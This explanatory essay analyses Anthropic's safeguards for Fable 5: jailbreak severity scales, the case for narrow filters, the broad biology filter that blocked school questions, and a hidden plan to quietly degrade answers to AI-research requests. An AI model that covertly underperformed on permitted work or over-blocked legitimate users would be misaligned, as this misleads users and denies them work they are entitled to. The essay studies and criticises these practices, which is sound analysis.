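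Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably also be rated CJS-0. The rule is sensible for judging how much damage the demonstrated output could do. It is riskier as a measure of how badly the safeguards failed, because scoring stops before anyone rates the technique's breadth. A careful researcher might demonstrate a jailbreak only on old, harmless flaws, and the technique could then get a low rating even if it also works on dangerous ones. To avoid this, reviewers would have to test it on harder tasks before deciding that the capability gain was zero.

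Anthropic still called its scale an early draft in late November 2026, by which time the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of a similar one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called the two "strikingly similar" but found no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the new one. The Forum's framework scores four components, nearly identical to Anthropic's, from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The capability gain score sets both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

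The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, so neither scale was yet an adopted standard. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum wants a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, not biology, where Anthropic says Fable 5 without safeguards could offer help that is unavailable elsewhere.

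## Why are the filters narrow, and does the case for that hold?

A few kinds of misuse could kill a great many people, but every filter mistakenly blocks some harmless work. Anthropic therefore argues for narrow filters, with strict filtering only where the harm would be extreme and the model gives a wrongdoer help that other tools don't. For other harms, Anthropic relies mainly on the model's own refusals.

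"Narrow" can mean that the filters cover few subjects, or that they block little within each subject. Anthropic's 2025 filters were narrow in both senses. Fable 5's filters still cover few subjects, but at launch they blocked nearly everything in biology.

### From a few weapons to most of biology

The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which has been revised many times, commits Anthropic to safeguards that depend on what a model can do. An earlier version required stricter protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

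Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. It limited them to extended help with weapons projects, where that help went beyond what people could already do without a language model. They were not meant to block single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although they sometimes would.

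Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity specialists described weapons development as slow, skilled work that often fails. Single facts therefore mattered little, and a model would contribute mostly through repeated conversations over a long period. This makes a jailbreak that works reliably for weeks much more dangerous than one leaked answer. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt vetted customers from some blocks.

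Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before Fable 5's release. It has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with new ones. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model behind Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

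Anthropic widened the biology filter anyway. At launch, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help and models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its exercises illustrates the concern. Six biologists, three generalists and three plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. But a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five, so the exercise is weak evidence that the model cancels out the advantage of specialist knowledge.

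### When is a block worth it?

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that a block would prevent, and C the cost of blocking a harmless request. Letting the request through has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is better when pH is larger, which gives

p > C / (C + H)

Anthropic gives no figures for C or H, so the table uses invented ones. C is 1 for an outright block and 0.1 when the fallback model answers instead, assuming that its answer keeps nine tenths of the value for a harmless user.

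| Harm that a block would prevent | Block outright if p is above | Use a fallback if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a scam message (H = 9) | 10% | 1.1% |
| Catastrophic (H = 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For the ordinary harm, blocking requests outright is worthwhile only if more than one in ten is harmful. For the catastrophic harm, blocking is worthwhile even if it stops almost 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Offering a fallback lowers both thresholds about tenfold, so a developer that does this can justify blocking many more requests.

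However, the table assumes that the fallback prevents as much harm as an outright block. If Opus gives a wrongdoer nine tenths of the help that Fable would have given, the fallback prevents only about a tenth of the harm. H and C then both shrink tenfold, and the threshold returns to where it was. A fallback therefore justifies more blocking only if the weaker model is nearly as good for harmless users but much worse for wrongdoers. That is plausible for a student's question about cells, but less so for dual-use research, where the same skills help both groups.

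Uplift also matters in this formula. If a wrongdoer can get equally good help elsewhere, a block prevents no harm, so H is zero and no request is worth blocking.

For catastrophic harms, the rule requires more precision than any filter has. A filter can't reliably distinguish a request with a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful from one with a one in a million chance. If the average biology question is above the threshold, the developer may have to block the whole subject until it has a filter that can identify the safe questions. If H is large enough, the rule can justify blocking almost anything, so the argument depends heavily on estimates of harm and uplift that outsiders can hardly check.

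The rule doesn't explain why ordinary harms should have no filter. A request that is 90% likely to be for a scam message, for example, is far above the 10% threshold. The case for narrow filters also assumes that the model already declines most such requests, so a filter would add little. And it assumes that mistakes add up across subjects. If Anthropic ran 20 filters and each stopped a different 0.05% of traffic, the rate in its December trial, together they would stop 1%.

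### The safety margin

Under the rule, the safety margin contains requests that are probably harmless but whose probability of being harmful still exceeds C/(C + H). Blocking these requests can be the right policy even though it usually means misjudging the user.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are narrow, and that a minor one gets a user only into the margin, not to the harmful behaviour beyond it. In an invented example, a plainly harmful request scores 0.9 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.4. A filter that blocks scores above 0.6 would let the disguised request through. One that blocks scores above 0.3 would stop it, but would also block many harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6.

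Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 because the model was more dangerous without safeguards and because the company wanted to release it soon. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, but it still prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to delay the model by weeks or months.

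This was a strong argument in June. A delay would have kept everyone from using Fable 5, while the broad filter kept biologists from using only part of it, which they couldn't have used during a delay either. But the argument justifies a wide margin only for the time needed to build a better filter, which for biology lasted until August.

Anthropic had made the cyber filter stricter in the meantime, retraining it in June to block the technique in the Amazon report. By the company's own account, this technique gave an attacker nothing new, so H should have been close to zero and the rule would not have supported a block. A likely reason for the change is that the government's export controls had made even a minor jailbreak very damaging to the company.

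### Does the scope follow capability?

Anthropic says it matches each model's safeguards to what the model can do. The best test of this is to compare two successive Opus models. Opus 5 doesn't trigger a fallback for biology requests, but its successor, Opus 5.5, does for dual-use ones, and Anthropic attributes the change to the newer model's greater ability. Stricter filters are awkward to sell to customers who upgrade, so the change is reasonable evidence that Anthropic applies the principle even when it is inconvenient. But Anthropic also judges the capability itself, and the help page that explains the change gives no test results to support that judgment.

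Other changes fit the principle less well. The August update let through many more biology questions even though the model hadn't changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws more freely than Fable 5 was, though nobody has suggested that it is worse at finding them. Capability seems to explain when Anthropic adds a filter, but what the filter blocks also depends on its quality, on users' complaints and, in June, on the government.

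In June, Fable 5's filter also blocked school biology questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered. No gap in capability could make these questions dangerous on Fable 5 but safe on Opus 4.8. The filter blocked them because it could not yet tell school biology from weapons research.

### Who pays, and who decides?

**Defenders and biologists lose most.** The rule treats C as a single number, but some users lose far more from a block than others. Anthropic says in its launch post that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own specialists, and a drug designer using Fable 5 gets none of that benefit. Blocks can also cause harm, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender fails to find.

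Anthropic replies that its rules already account for how useful each activity is to attackers and defenders. It offers verified access for legitimate work that it still blocks. This is a good answer for customers who qualify for a programme that includes the model they need, but a biologist outside an approved organisation gets only the fallback.

**Help that is available elsewhere should not be blocked.** Anthropic largely agrees. Its 2025 filters targeted only help that added to existing tools, and its July rules make the same distinction for software flaws. It can also fairly argue that a model can help a wrongdoer even when the facts are public. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 valued the way it combined published knowledge into a design, which few people could have done for them on demand. That supports blocking some research questions that draw on several textbook facts, but not questions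 about the individual facts.

Under this principle, the reason to filter Anthropic's model disappears if another developer releases an equally capable model without filters, because Anthropic's model then gives a wrongdoer nothing extra. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Legal rules that bind every developer would avoid this, and Anthropic says it wants such "strong regulation".

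**Protection against other harms depends mostly on the model's training.** Anthropic reports in its system card that the model behind Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. It says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt in its own chat product. Developers who build on the API write their own system prompts, so their users presumably don't get the fix automatically.

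A filter might be a poor remedy for self-harm, because cutting off a reply to someone in crisis could also do harm. This argument for narrow filters doesn't apply to fraud, where blocking a scam message harms only the scammer. For fraud, the case for narrow filters depends on assuming that the model's refusals are good enough. Anthropic doesn't assume this everywhere, since it has a "general_harms" category and runs separate filters on some of the activities that its cyber rules leave out.

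Anthropic itself writes the thresholds, tests the model against them and writes the filter's constitution. It revised the threshold for new weapons two weeks before releasing a model that it judged to fall short of that threshold. It says the revision was meant to track the threat better, and it restricted the model anyway, so there is no good reason to assume bad faith, but customers have to rely on the company's own account.

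Government institutes test models and safeguards, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the August biology rules. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. The filters thus prevent most outsiders, who lack special access, from checking the capability claims that justify them.

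### The dispute over AI research

The argument about who decides became public because of a passage on page 13 of the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Unlike the cyber and biology filters, these restrictions would be invisible, and no other model would take over the request.

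According to the passage, Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or apply a small trained change to the model's weights. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a further assurance that these methods should have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making the model less useful for this work. Under the published plan, the user would have received a weakened answer from Fable 5 itself, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the restriction as quiet rerouting to a lesser model.

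Anthropic gave a safety reason. It feared that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

The plan drew immediate criticism. Understanding AI reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", and that critics feared it would interfere with academic research and benchmarking. Fortune quoted one critic who called concentrating such capabilities "net negative for humanity". Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to run its visible filters and asked why there wasn't a visible filter for AI research too.

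Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its apology and explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter to learn what it blocks, and that building one to withstand this takes time. It said a hidden restriction can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic called choosing the hidden version for these reasons "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

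The explanation is consistent with the rest of Anthropic's argument, because probing is one reason why visible filters need a wide margin. But it leaves out much of the harm of secrecy, because a hidden restriction also affects users whose answers it never weakens. Suppose that 300 requests in a million get a weakened answer, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, and that each answer loses half its value. The direct loss equals 150 full answers. If users then distrust 100,000 other answers enough to spend a hundredth of their value on checking them, the loss from distrust equals 1,000 full answers. Only the 0.03% comes from Anthropic, and the other figures are assumptions.

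Hidden weakening was also hard to do without side effects. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. The company monitored the problem and reported no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched.

The reversal ended the secrecy but left open whether the restriction should exist. Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick correction but said it did not fully restore the lost trust. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wrote that dropping the category altogether would be much better.

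### Do commercial restrictions fit the safety argument?

The filter against distillation serves Anthropic's business, but it also fits the safety argument fairly well. If a wrongdoer could use an unguarded copy of Fable 5, Anthropic's biology and cyber filters would protect much less.

The case for "frontier_llm" is weaker. Anthropic says it is concerned about developers without adequate safeguards, but the filter applies to all developers, however careful they are. The help page for the Opus models lists where blocked security and biology customers can apply for wider access, but it lists no such route for AI developers. If safety were the only aim, developers with good safeguards would probably have some way to qualify.

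The model's limited capability in AI research also weakens the case for this filter. The model behind Fable 5 was close to the threshold for new biological weapons, so a precautionary filter on biology is understandable. In AI research, Anthropic judged that the model remained "well below" its own engineers and was not close to replacing its researchers. The filter could still prevent some harm, because a model can speed up a competitor's work without replacing anyone. But there is much less evidence of danger than in biology, and Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was.

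Anthropic's wording weakens its case. The system card describes the hidden version under a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic justifies the filter partly by mentioning that using Claude to build competing models already breaks the terms of service. Lambert called the hidden version a market entrenchment tactic. It's unclear from the record whether safety or competition mattered more, and both motives could be real. Still, the argument for narrow filters depends on extreme harm and clear uplift, and Anthropic has shown neither for this category.

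### How could outsiders test narrowness?

A narrow filter should block restricted requests but far fewer of the requests just outside the boundary. To test this, researchers could collect real, permitted tasks from people who work near the boundary, such as nurses, biology teachers and staff who investigate cyberattacks. Independent judges would check each task against the published rules, and the researchers would report the block rate for each subject and profession. They would then compare these rates with those for tasks further from the boundary.

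The sample would have to be much larger than those in the tests published so far. In the June exam test, the filter blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, but that result is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 18%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 tasks from each profession with no blocks. The same test is strong evidence that the biology filter was not narrow in June, but it can't show how narrow the filter is now because it predates the August update.

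The cyber filter can be tested this way because Anthropic has published a detailed list of permitted work. In biology, it has named only a few restricted fields, so judges would often disagree about whether a task was permitted. They would need the filter's constitution, or at least a set of examples that Anthropic had labelled.

Anthropic could produce some of these figures. In 2025 it said its offline monitoring let it identify the false positive rate, and it gave reducing false positives as one reason for keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. So far it has published an average across all sessions, a relative reduction for biology and a ranking of its categories. None of these shows how often the filter blocks a nurse or a biology teacher whose question the rules allow.
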